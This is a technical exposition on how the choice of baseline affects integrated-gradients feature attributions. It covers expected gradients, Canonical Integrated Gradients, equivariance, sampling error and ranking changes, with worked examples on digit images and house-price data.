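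### Equivariance of each rule

The last two columns of the table show whether each rule is equivariant when each feature is shifted or rescaled separately. "With range" means the rule is equivariant if the limits of the valid range are transformed along with the data.

| Baseline rule | What "absent" means | Characteristic error | Shift | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | One fixed value | No credit for features at that value | Fails | Passes |
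| Other constant | One fixed value | No credit for features at that value | Fails | Fails |
| Black and white pair | Either end of the scale | Little credit for mid-grey | With range | With range |
| Input plus a constant | An equal change in every feature | Same order as the plain gradient | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum distance | The farther end of the range | Baseline is a negative of the input | With range | With range |
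| Blur | No fine detail | Credit for edges, little for interiors | Only if blurring leaves the shift unchanged | Only if neighbours share a factor |
| Uniform noise | Any valid value, equally likely | Chance matches in one draw, mid-grey on average | With range | With range |
| Gaussian noise around the input | A value known only roughly | Zero in linear models | Passes | Only if the noise rescales too |
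| Nearest example of another class | The closest real alternative | Irrelevant differences | Passes | Fails unless distances are in standard deviations |
| GANMEX | The closest realistic alternative | Depends on the generator's quality | Passes, up to retraining | Fails |
| Adversarial gradient integration | Evidence for another class | Imperceptible changes as evidence | Passes | Fails |
| Local path integration | Typical images with similar scores | Very broad neighbourhoods | Passes | Passes |
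| FRInGe | Equal probability for every class | May stop short of its target | Only if the smoothing ignores the shift | Fails |

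## Baselines taken from the data's expected value

A baseline can also come from an average over the data. Papers use similar words for three different procedures, which give different attributions in most nonlinear models. Here $X$ denotes a randomly chosen row of the data.

- The mean-input baseline is the vector of feature means, $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The user runs integrated gradients (IG) once, from that vector.
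- Expected gradients (EG) runs IG from many rows of the data and averages the attributions.
- A neutral baseline is an input, or a set of inputs, for which the model's prediction equals the average prediction.

### The mean input

For any matrix $A$ and shift $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[AX + t] = A\,\mathbb{E}[X] + t .$$

Computing the mean of the converted data therefore gives the same baseline as converting the old mean, so the rule is equivariant. By affine scale invariance (ASI), IG with the mean as its baseline gives the same attributions whether temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and whether or not a checkerboard is added to the digits. The equivariance also holds exactly for the mean of a finite training set.

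The matrix $A$ may mix features. As shown earlier, mixing changes the attributions of individual features, but not the total for each group of mixed features. The vector of per-feature medians is less robust to mixing. In the three rows $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both medians are 0, but the median of $x_1 + x_2$ is 1.

A mean stored in the old units, however, is as arbitrary a baseline as the zero vector.

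### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced EG to avoid the choice of a single reference. They also wanted a method cheap enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions. Their formula combines the average over baselines and the average along the path in one expectation:

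$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The distribution $D$ is usually the training data. The software estimates the expectation as follows:

1. Pick a row $x'$ of the data at random.
2. Pick a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at random, with all values equally likely.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
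4. Multiply each feature's derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Repeat $k$ times and average the products for each feature.

Averaging the completeness equation for IG over the baselines gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

so EG explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, favour baselines drawn from the data for models of brain scans, because the activity of a resting brain is rarely zero.

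Converting the data turns each row $x'$ into $T(x')$. Affine maps keep straight lines straight, so for a per-feature map, ASI makes each term of the average the same as before, and EG with baselines from the data is equivariant:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(T(x), T(X), f \circ T^{-1})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X, f)\big].$$

The estimates agree draw by draw if both runs use the same rows and the same values of $\alpha$.

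#### Logarithms

Taking logarithms of the inputs turns the straight lines into curves, so both methods' attributions change. The mean-input baseline also changes, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with data rows $(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$ and input $(2,4)$. The mean of the original values is $(2.5, 2.5)$, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to $(2,2)$ in the original values.

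| Method | Original values | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean input | −1.63 and 3.38, total 1.75 | 0 and 4, total 4 |
| Expected gradients | −2.75 and 2.25, total −0.5 | −2.83 and 2.33, total −0.5 |

The EG total depends only on the model's predictions, so a re-encoding that preserves them doesn't change it. In this example, the EG attributions change much less than those computed with the mean input as the baseline.

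Sundararajan and Najmi describe a random-baseline version of Shapley–Shubik that averages the attributions over random rows. It avoids even this change, giving −2.75 and 2.25 in both encodings.

### The prediction at the average and the average prediction

In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the mean input and EG both give feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. There is no reason to pay for many baselines. In a curved model, the prediction at the mean input generally differs from the average prediction. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the gap is approximately

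$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] - f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \approx \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\Sigma_{ij}.$$

A working paper by Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, illustrates the gap with the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and standard normal. The mean input is $(0,0)$, where the model predicts 1. The average prediction is 2, because $(X_1 - 1)^2$ averages 2. The function is a sum of one-feature terms, so IG has a closed form:

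$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - (x'_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_2 - x'_2 .$$

At the input $(2.5, 1)$, the model predicts 3.25. The mean-input baseline attributes 1.25 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, which add up to 2.25. EG subtracts the average of $(X_1 - 1)^2$ instead of its value at the mean input, so it attributes 0.25 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, which add up to 1.25. The more important feature is therefore $x_1$ with the mean-input baseline and $x_2$ with EG.

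A large gap between $f(\mathbb{E}[X])$ and the average prediction, both of which are easy to compute, means that the two methods' attributions sum to different totals. When the gap is small, the individual attributions can still differ. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with the same features, both numbers are 0, but at $(1,1)$ the mean-input baseline gives attributions of 1 and −1, while EG gives 0 and 0.

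### How many draws expected gradients needs

The error of a random average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws, while halving the error of IG's evenly spaced sum takes about twice as many steps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also reports that EG is further from completeness than IG with the same number of samples.

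In Hentschel's example, a single EG draw for $x_1$ at $(2.5, 1)$ has a variance of about 32.5. The choice of row contributes 6, and the random position on the path contributes 26.5. With 100 draws, the number Erion and colleagues used for their heatmaps, the standard error would be 0.57. With the Distill article's 500 draws, it would be 0.25, as large as the attribution itself. This attribution is small, but small attributions are common when a model has hundreds of features.

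Using both $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ for each row avoids most of that error. It removes the path error here because the gradient changes linearly along the path. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 600 rows, or 1,200 gradients, compared with about 3,250 gradients for independent draws. In a deep network the gradient is not linear along the path, so a user needs more points per row. Lelièvre and Chen use 32 baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per input.

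Completeness can help locate the error. With exact integration, the attributions from the chosen rows add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction for those rows. If the computed total differs from this, the error lies in the path sum. If the average prediction for those rows differs from the average over the whole dataset, the sample of baselines is unrepresentative. Errors in individual features can cancel in both checks.

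Erion and colleagues found that a single draw per training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds only one gradient computation per step. The finding doesn't justify using one draw to explain a single prediction.

Too few draws can also distort an importance ranking. Hentschel points out that the absolute value of a noisy estimate is too large on average. If a feature's true attribution is 0 and the error is roughly normal with standard error $s$, the absolute value averages about $0.8s$. Features whose attributions vary most between baselines therefore tend to rank too high.

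If the inputs and the baselines come from the same data, every feature's signed attributions average to exactly zero over all pairs of rows. This is because reversing a path reverses the sign of every attribution, so $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = -\mathrm{IG}_i(x', x)$ and the terms cancel. The result holds for any model and any data. Hentschel finds it for both features in a simulation, but explains it by the symmetry of the feature distribution, which is not required. A dataset-wide ranking by EG therefore needs absolute values or some other measure of size.

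### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Hentschel argues that the user should first ask why the model predicts $f(x)$ and not what it would predict with no information about this case. This neutral prediction $f_0$ is the average outcome for regression and the vector of class frequencies for classification. If the model is right on average, the average outcome equals the average prediction.

Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction. In the example, they form the curve $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) averages IG over the data on this curve:

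$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X) \,\big|\, f(X) = f_0\big].$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f_0$. Common inputs on the curve count for more than rare ones.

#### Kernel weights and the correction

With continuous data, hardly any row has a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so CIG uses rows whose predictions are close to it. The calculation for a model with one output goes as follows:

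1. Run the model on every row $x^{(j)}$ and record the gap $r_j = f(x^{(j)}) - f_0$.
2. Choose a bandwidth $\tau$, which sets how close counts as close. Hentschel suggests a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth.
3. Give each row a kernel weight $q_j$ proportional to $\exp\big(-\tfrac12 (r_j/\tau)^2\big)$, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Correct the weights so that the average gap is exactly zero.
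5. Run IG from the rows and take the weighted average of the attributions.

The correction changes the weights as little as possible, measured by $\sum_j (w_j - q_j)^2/q_j$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the gaps under the kernel weights, the solution is

$$w_j = q_j\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_j - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The new weights still add up to 1, because the deviations $r_j - \mu$ average zero. The new average gap is $\mu - \mu\,\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 0$. A small example with three rows and $\tau = 1$ shows the size of the change:

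| Gap from the neutral prediction | Kernel weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.373 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | 0.543 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Weighted average gap | 0.065 | 0 |

The formula can produce negative weights. Setting them to zero and rescaling the others would generally undo the correction, so Hentschel solves the problem again with the added condition that no weight is negative. A solution exists only if $f_0$ lies between the smallest and largest predictions in the data. If it doesn't, the model is badly calibrated or the data come from a different population.

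Nearly all the weight usually falls on a few rows. Users can keep those rows, repeat the correction and run IG only from them. Hentschel also recommends reporting the effective number of baselines, $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, which equals the number of rows when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one row dominates.

For a classifier with $p$ classes, the method uses the scores before the softmax, with their average subtracted. A row then has to be close to neutral in $p - 1$ dimensions. The theoretically best bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/(p+3)}$ for $n$ rows. For a single-output regression, the factor is $n^{-1/5}$, or 0.06 for a million rows. With 1,000 classes it is 0.99, so a million rows barely narrow the neighbourhood. CIG therefore seems better suited to regression and to problems with few classes.

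#### Equivariance

Like local path integration, CIG selects its baselines by the model's outputs, so it is equivariant under any per-feature affine map. Even a nonlinear map such as a logarithm leaves its weights unchanged, although it curves the integration paths.

This does not extend to the single baseline that Hentschel offers for audits and other cases where someone has to inspect one reference. That baseline is the neutral point closest to the mean of the data in Euclidean distance, which in the example is about $(-0.37, 0.13)$. If we record $x_2$ in units ten times as large, its values shrink to a tenth, so moving along $x_2$ adds less to the distance and the nearest neutral point becomes $(-0.02, 0.96)$ in the old units. The attributions at $(2.5, 1)$ then change from 0.38 and 0.87 to 1.21 and 0.04, which reverses their ranking. Measuring each feature in standard deviations before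 searching for the nearest point removes the problem.

Averaging the neutral inputs into one point does not give a neutral baseline either. The neutral inputs on the curve average to about $(0.02, 0.45)$, where the model predicts about 1.4 instead of 2.

#### The example under all three rules

In Hentschel's simulation, neutral inputs have an average $(X_1 - 1)^2$ of 1.56, below the overall average of 2, and an average $X_2$ of 0.44, above the overall average of 0. At $(2.5, 1)$, CIG therefore gives about $2.25 - 1.56 = 0.69$ to $x_1$ and $1 - 0.44 = 0.56$ to $x_2$.

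| Baseline | Compared with a prediction of | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | $x_1$ |
| Expected gradients | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | $x_2$ |
| Canonical Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.25 | $x_1$ |

The top feature changes twice, although all three rules are equivariant. No change of units could show which answer to prefer.

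CIG's attributions vary less from one baseline to another than EG's. The variances of the two attributions sum to 7 for EG (6 from $(X_1 - 1)^2$ and 1 from $X_2$) and 1.83 for CIG, so EG needs 3.83 times as many baselines for the same precision. Both figures assume exact integration along each path. The lower variance is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make CIG's comparison more appropriate, since a single fixed baseline has no sampling variance.

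Every baseline on the neutral curve also gives the same total attribution. If an unusual baseline raises the attribution of $x_1$, it lowers that of $x_2$ by the same amount. Completeness therefore holds for every sample of neutral baselines, so checking it can't show whether the sample is too small.

CIG's attribution for $x_2$ depends on the term in $x_1$, even though the two features are independent, because the condition $f(X) = f_0$ restricts which values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can occur together. This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, and $x_2$ is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both features average 0, but only $(-1, 1)$ gives the neutral prediction of 0. At $(3, 1)$, the mean-input baseline and EG both give attributions of 3 and 1, while CIG gives 4 and 0. Hentschel notes that the methods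 agree for linear models with Gaussian features.

### Averages that resemble no real input

The average of many photographs is a grey blur. In a table where 60% of houses are brick, 30% wood and 10% stone, the average house is 0.6 brick, 0.3 wood and 0.1 stone. A network isn't trained on inputs like these, so its output for them may be meaningless.

A mean baseline can give misleading attributions even if the model's predictions are reasonable on all real data. Suppose a single feature is −2 in half of the rows and 2 in the other half, and the model computes $\max(0, 1 - |x|)$. The model predicts 0 for every row but 1 at the mean input, which is 0. IG from the mean therefore gives every row an attribution of −1, because it compares each row with a point where there are no data. EG gives every row an attribution of 0.

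EG and CIG start from real rows, so their endpoints are realistic, but the points between two rows need not be. The path from −2 to 2 crosses the same peak, and the result is 0 only because the rise and the fall belong to the same feature. In a model with several features, the rise could be attributed to one feature and the fall to another. The Distill article also acknowledges that interpolated images generally lie outside the training distribution. The mean input has a practical advantage, since a user can look at it and check how the model responds to it before relying on it.

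### Credit for background features

Baselines taken from the data, unlike a black baseline, can assign attribution to the black background of a digit, because a background pixel differs from the same pixel in every training image that has a stroke there. This looks like noise to someone who expects the explanation to highlight the digit.

The Distill article tests that expectation on a version of MNIST with a small patch in the top left corner, whose brightness encodes the class. The network gets more than 99% of the test images right. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produces a convincing outline of the digit, while EG highlights the corner. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so a black baseline would give it no attribution. When the classes are equally common, the average patch is mid-grey,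 so EG can give the black patch attribution for being darker than average.

A feature that the model ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere, so IG with any baseline and EG both give it zero attribution. Conditional-expectation Shapley values also average over data, but they can give such a feature credit. They measure how much knowing a feature's value changes the expected prediction, which they compute by averaging predictions over the rows that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model computes $x_2^2$ and the input is a rare row $(5, 5)$. The other rows are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, equally often. Knowing either $x_1 = 5$ or $x_2 = 5$ identifies the rare row, whose prediction is 25. This is 22.5 above the average prediction for the other rows, and the method divides that difference equally between the two features. EG gives 0 to $x_1$ and all 22.5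 to $x_2$.

The objection is stronger when the model does respond to the background, but only on unrealistic blends of images. The midpoint between a photograph of a beach and one of a dog is a transparent overlay of both, and the network's gradients there may be poor evidence of how it classifies dogs.

Averaging over baselines does not generally remove such biases. Deng and colleagues recommend it because it makes a single baseline less likely to dominate the result. It does reduce the effect of drawing an unusual baseline at random, but in a linear model EG equals IG with the mean as baseline, so a feature at its mean still gets zero attribution. Rows of the training data also generally fail Deng and colleagues' own criterion that all features should differ from the baseline by similar amounts.

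### The choice of population

Every rule in this section averages over some dataset. In the weather example, a day with 10 °C and 40% humidity got attributions of −2 for temperature and −6 for humidity, relative to averages of 12 °C and 50%. If we instead average over data from a place with means of 25 °C and 35%, the attributions become −15 and 3. Temperature now ranks first by absolute value, and humidity has changed sign. Both baselines are equivariant, so both pass a unit-change test.

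A training set can also differ from the population that users have in mind. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a blood marker averages 10 in healthy people and 30 in sick ones. The population mean is 10.2, but developers often balance the classes for training, which raises the mean to 20. If the model's risk score rises linearly with the marker, a value of 15 gets a positive attribution with the population mean as the baseline and a negative one with the training mean.

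Shapley methods have the same problem. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) observes that users often choose the full training sample, a random subsample or cluster centres as the background because these are representative or convenient. Cluster centres add a dependence on the features' units, because the usual algorithm, k-means, groups rows by Euclidean distance.

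The best defense of this dependence on the population is that it reflects a real choice of comparison. The answer to "Why is this patient's risk high?" depends on whether the patient is compared with the general population or with other patients on the ward. A baseline of zeros also implies a comparison, but one that is harder to understand. The defense works only if the user states which population supplied the average and can justify that choice.

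Some summaries of attributions over a dataset depend less on the choice of baseline. Lelièvre and Chen's method multiplies each attribution by the difference between the true output $y$ and its mean, averages the products over the dataset, and divides by the standard deviations of $y$ and of the predictions. The results add up to the correlation between predictions and true outputs. If the model is a sum of one-feature terms, changing the baseline shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input. The product of this constant shift and $y - \mathbb{E}[y]$ averages to zero, so the baseline doesn't affect the result. In models with interactions, it can still affect how the correlation is divided among the features.

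### Other meanings of "neutral"

Hentschel calls the question behind CIG canonical and says that other questions add information to the benchmark, but he accepts that they can be legitimate. For example, an explanation of why a bank rejected a loan application can use accepted applications as the baselines. An explanation of a newborn girl's predicted adult height can use girls as the baselines, with the average for girls as the neutral prediction.

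"No information" can mean more than one thing. For a disease with a frequency of 1%, Hentschel's neutral prediction is a probability of 1%, while the maximum-entropy baseline that Tan proposes aims for equal probabilities, here 50%. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability of 20%, and we attribute the log-odds. With the class frequency as the baseline, the attributions add up to +3.2, because 20% is an unusually high risk for this disease. With equal probabilities, they add up to −1.4, because 20% is below even odds. The class frequency is probably more useful to a doctor, but a developer who wants to know why the classifier chose "healthy" over "sick" might prefer equal probabilities.

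EG is also neutral in a weaker sense if the model's average prediction equals $f_0$, because its attributions then add up to the same total as CIG's. Hentschel treats CIG as the target and calls EG biased for dividing that total differently, but CIG would be biased by the same reasoning if EG were the target. The argument for requiring each baseline to be neutral, not just neutral on average, is that this matches the stated question more closely.

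Hentschel says that CIG inherits the axiomatic properties of IG, but CIG loses linearity because the set of neutral inputs depends on the model. The example is the sum of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ and $x_2$, and CIG can be applied to each term separately at $(2.5, 1)$. The first term gives 0.25 to $x_1$, because its neutral inputs have $(x_1 - 1)^2 = 2$. The second gives 1 to $x_2$, because its only neutral value is 0. These sum to EG's attributions for the whole model, 0.25 and 1, whereas CIG applied to the whole model gives 0.69 and 0.56. The mean input and EG keep linearity because their baselines depend only on the data. Linearity matters to anyone who explains an ensemble by averaging its members' attributions.

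## How the baseline changes which features rank highest

When a bank has to give a rejected applicant the main reasons for its decision, ranking the right features highest matters more than computing exact attributions. Two baselines can rank different features highest even if both are equivariant and both sets of attributions satisfy completeness.

### When two features swap places

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, integrated gradients (IG) from a baseline $b$ gives feature $i$ the attribution

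$$A_i = w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) use this formula in *Carefully choose the baseline* to show that even the simplest model has no single correct attribution. The obvious attribution, $w_i x_i$, assumes a baseline of zero. Moving the baseline has the same effect as shifting the origin, so if the baseline is unrestricted, features with nonzero weights can again receive any attributions and therefore be ranked in any order.

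Suppose that feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ by signed value, and we move the baseline from $b$ to $b'$. Each attribution falls by the feature's weight times the change in its baseline value. The two features therefore swap places exactly when

$$w_i(b'_i - b_i) - w_j(b'_j - b_j) > A_i - A_j .$$

The left side does not contain $x$, so moving the baseline changes the gap between the two features by the same amount for every input. It reverses their order only where the gap was smaller than that amount.

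The same reasoning applies to any sum of one-feature functions, such as the earlier example $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$. Hentschel calculates that switching from expected gradients (EG) to Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) adds 0.44 to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts 0.44 from that of $x_2$ at every input, so $x_1$ gains 0.88 relative to $x_2$. At $(2.5, 1)$, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.75 lower than that of $x_2$ under EG, so it is slightly higher under CIG. If it were 2 lower under EG, it would still be lower under CIG.

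For a ranking by absolute value, feature $i$ leads when

$$\frac{|x_i - b_i|}{|x_j - b_j|} > \frac{|w_j|}{|w_i|} .$$

In the weather model $\theta + 0.6h$, a day with 10 °C and 40% humidity got attributions of −2 for temperature and −6 for humidity from a baseline of 12 °C and 50%. If the humidity baseline stays at 50%, temperature ranks first when its own baseline is below 4 °C or above 16 °C, because its attribution is then larger than 6 in magnitude.

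#### Limits on the baseline

Restricting each baseline value to the range of the data, between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, caps the size of the attributions but still allows every ranking of the features if each $x_i$ is strictly inside its range. For a positive weight, the attribution lies between $w_i(x_i - u_i)$ and $w_i(x_i - l_i)$. This interval contains zero and some numbers on either side of it, so we can choose baseline values that give the features small attributions in any order.

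Limiting baselines to the valid input range restricts the ranking only when an input value is at an end of that range. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and weights are positive, a white pixel cannot get a negative attribution and a black pixel cannot get a positive one, so the black pixel can never rank above the white one by signed value. Either pixel can still rank higher by absolute value.

Keeping the baseline close to the mean gives more protection. If every $b_i$ has to stay within $c$ standard deviations $s_i$ of the feature's mean, two features can swap by signed value only if their gap at the mean is smaller than

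$$c\,\big(|w_i|s_i + |w_j|s_j\big).$$

Suppose the standard deviations in the weather example are 5 degrees and 10 percentage points. The gap at the mean is 4 and the bracket is $5 + 6 = 11$, so the order can change once $c$ exceeds $4/11 \approx 0.36$. Two weather stations in the same region could easily differ by that much.

A constant baseline has only one number to vary, but this can be enough. Take two pixels with values of 0.6 and 0.9 and weights of 2 and 1:

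| Baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.2 | 0.9 | First |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.4 | Second |
| White (1) | −0.8 | −0.1 | First |

The order changes at a baseline of 0.3 and changes back at 0.7. Someone who tried only black and white baselines would wrongly conclude that the ranking does not depend on the baseline.

A user could also deliberately choose a baseline that makes particular features stand out in a visualisation. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, a 2024 simulation study, shows how baseline values can have this effect.

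### Interactions reorder features at a fixed total

For the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the integral gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac12 (x_2 - b_2)(x_1 + b_1).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_1 b_2 - x_2 b_1 .$$

The features tie when the baseline lies on the straight line through the origin and the input. The first feature ranks higher on one side of that line, and the second ranks higher on the other. The table shows three baselines for the input $(2, 3)$.

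| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attributions | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 and 3 | Tie |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 and 4.5 | Second |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 and 2 | First |

All three baselines have an output of 0, so each set of attributions adds up to 6. Every baseline of the form $(b, 0)$ also has an output of 0, and the first feature then gets $1.5(2 - b)$. We can produce any split of the 6 by choosing $b$.

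Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, and all three baselines score exactly zero. That condition determines the sum of the attributions but not the ranking of the features. Someone who knows that zero means "absent" for both features has a good reason to prefer $(0, 0)$, but that reason comes from knowledge of the data, not from the score. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) similarly notes that baselines that are all neutral for a classifier can still lead to very different attributions.

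Switching to the Shapley–Shubik method would not change the three rankings, because it gives the same attributions as IG for products. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also proves this equality.

In a linear model, baselines with equal outputs can also rank features differently, but each feature's attribution depends only on its own baseline value. In the product, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ raises the second feature's attribution from 3 to 4.5, even though that feature's baseline value stays at 0.

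This difference suggests a check that takes one run of IG, with the old baseline $b$ as the baseline and the new one, $b'$, as the input. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the result for each feature equals the amount its attribution will fall, for every input, when $b'$ replaces $b$. If the actual change on a real input differs from this, the difference comes from interactions. For the product, running IG from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ gives 0 for both features, while the actual changes at $(2, 3)$ are −1.5 and +1.5, so interactions account for all of the change.

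### Measuring a change of ranking

Spearman's correlation compares the two rank positions of each feature. If $d_i$ is the difference between them and there are $n$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Kendall's $\tau$ instead takes the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's is easier to interpret because $(1 - \tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that have swapped, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has swapped.

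With many features, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations can both stay high while the top of the ranking changes. Suppose a second baseline reverses the order of the top five of 64 pixels and leaves the other 59 in place. Spearman's correlation is 0.999 and Kendall's is 0.990, although the leading pixel has dropped to fifth. With only three features, swapping the top two lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.5. Correlations from models with very different numbers of features are therefore hard to compare.

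The overlap of the top $k$ features measures agreement on the features most users look at. Some papers report the fraction of the $k$ features that the two lists share, and others report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 0.8 by the first measure and 0.67 by the second. The overlap expected by chance depends on the total number of features. Two random top-five lists share 8% of their features on average if there are 64 to choose from, but 26% if there are 19.

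If the user ranks features by absolute value, none of these measures detects a change of sign. A feature whose attribution changes from +3 to −3 keeps its rank, although it now counts against the output instead of for it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* describes keeping only absolute values as common practice. Sign changes are worth counting separately, except for features whose attributions are close to zero.

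Random sampling can also change feature rankings, even when the baseline stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, five times on the same inputs. On the dataset GMSC, the runs disagreed substantially even about which feature ranked highest. A user who compares two baseline rules should therefore first repeat one rule with a new random seed to measure how much disagreement comes from sampling. Only disagreement beyond that amount should be attributed to the baseline.

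### Why averages hide disagreement

Many reports rank features by their mean absolute attribution over a dataset. This average can be identical for two baselines that disagree about every single input. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with two inputs:

| Input | Attributions from (0, 0) | Attributions from (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 |
| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | −3 and −1 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

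The larger attribution belongs to a different feature in each row, but the averages match exactly.

Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. In a linear model, the mean absolute attribution of a feature is $|w_i|$ times its average distance from the baseline. If the feature is normally distributed with standard deviation $s_i$ and we move the baseline from the mean by $s_i/2$, this average distance grows by only 12%. Yet every attribution shifts by $|w_i|s_i/2$, which is 63% of the original mean absolute attribution. Some inputs are now closer to the baseline and others are further away, so most of the change cancels in the average.

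In Hentschel's simulation with $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ on a million inputs, the mean absolute attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.64 and 0.80 with the mean input as baseline, 1.78 and 0.80 with EG, and 1.68 and 0.87 with CIG. All three rules rank $x_1$ well above $x_2$ on average, although they did not all rank the same feature first at $(2.5, 1)$.

The cancellation stops once the baseline lies outside most of the data. At three standard deviations from the mean, nearly every input is on the same side of the baseline, and the average distance from the baseline is almost four times what it was with the baseline at the mean. The ranking then depends mainly on how far each feature's mean is from the baseline, and much less on how much the feature varies.

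### Handwritten digits and house prices

Hentschel also measured both kinds of disagreement on real data. The first dataset has 1,797 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. A network with two hidden layers was trained on 70% of the images and classified 98.1% of the other 540 correctly. Hentschel attributed the predicted class's pre-softmax score using four baseline rules: a black image, the mean training image, EG and CIG.

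The second model predicts the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The data describe 2,930 houses with 80 features, which become about 290 after each category gets its own column. Hentschel summed the attributions of these columns to get one value for each original feature. The network trained on half of the houses and reached an $R^2$ of 0.785 on the rest. This comparison included the mean input, EG, CIG and SHAP.

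The table compares each rule with CIG. The Pearson correlation is for the mean absolute attributions, and the last two columns are for single predictions.

| Data and baseline | Pearson correlation of averages | Median cosine similarity | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, black image | 0.754 | not given | not given |
| Digits, mean image | 0.990 | 0.94 | 59% |
| Digits, EG | 0.989 | 0.95 | 55% |
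| Houses, mean input | 0.995 | 0.988 | 80–83% |
| Houses, EG | 0.996 | 0.990 | 80–83% |

For the digits, the black baseline ranks pixels differently from the other three rules. Its Spearman correlations with them are between 0.833 and 0.840, while those three correlate with each other at 0.986 or more. On a typical image, the black baseline shares only two or three of its top five pixels with CIG, whereas the mean image and EG each share about four. Even the lower correlations may be somewhat inflated, because all four rules give zero to any pixel that is black in every image.

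The mean image, EG and CIG give almost interchangeable results on average, but their top-ranked features differ more on single images. EG and CIG rank a different pixel first on 45% of the images. The leading feature differs from CIG's for 17–20% of the houses. Random sampling probably explains little of this, since EG used 1,000 of the 1,465 training houses as baselines. Some of the swaps will be near-ties, in which the order hardly matters, and the percentages do not separate these from large changes.

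Hentschel concludes that sensitivity to the baseline is often modest when users choose among reasonable baselines. That seems right for a ranking over a whole dataset, but a one-in-five chance of seeing a different main reason is substantial for a person who receives an explanation of one prediction. The housing study also included no baseline comparable to the black image, such as a vector of raw zeros, which would describe a house built in the year 0 with no floor area. The closer agreement for houses therefore partly reflects which baselines Hentschel compared.

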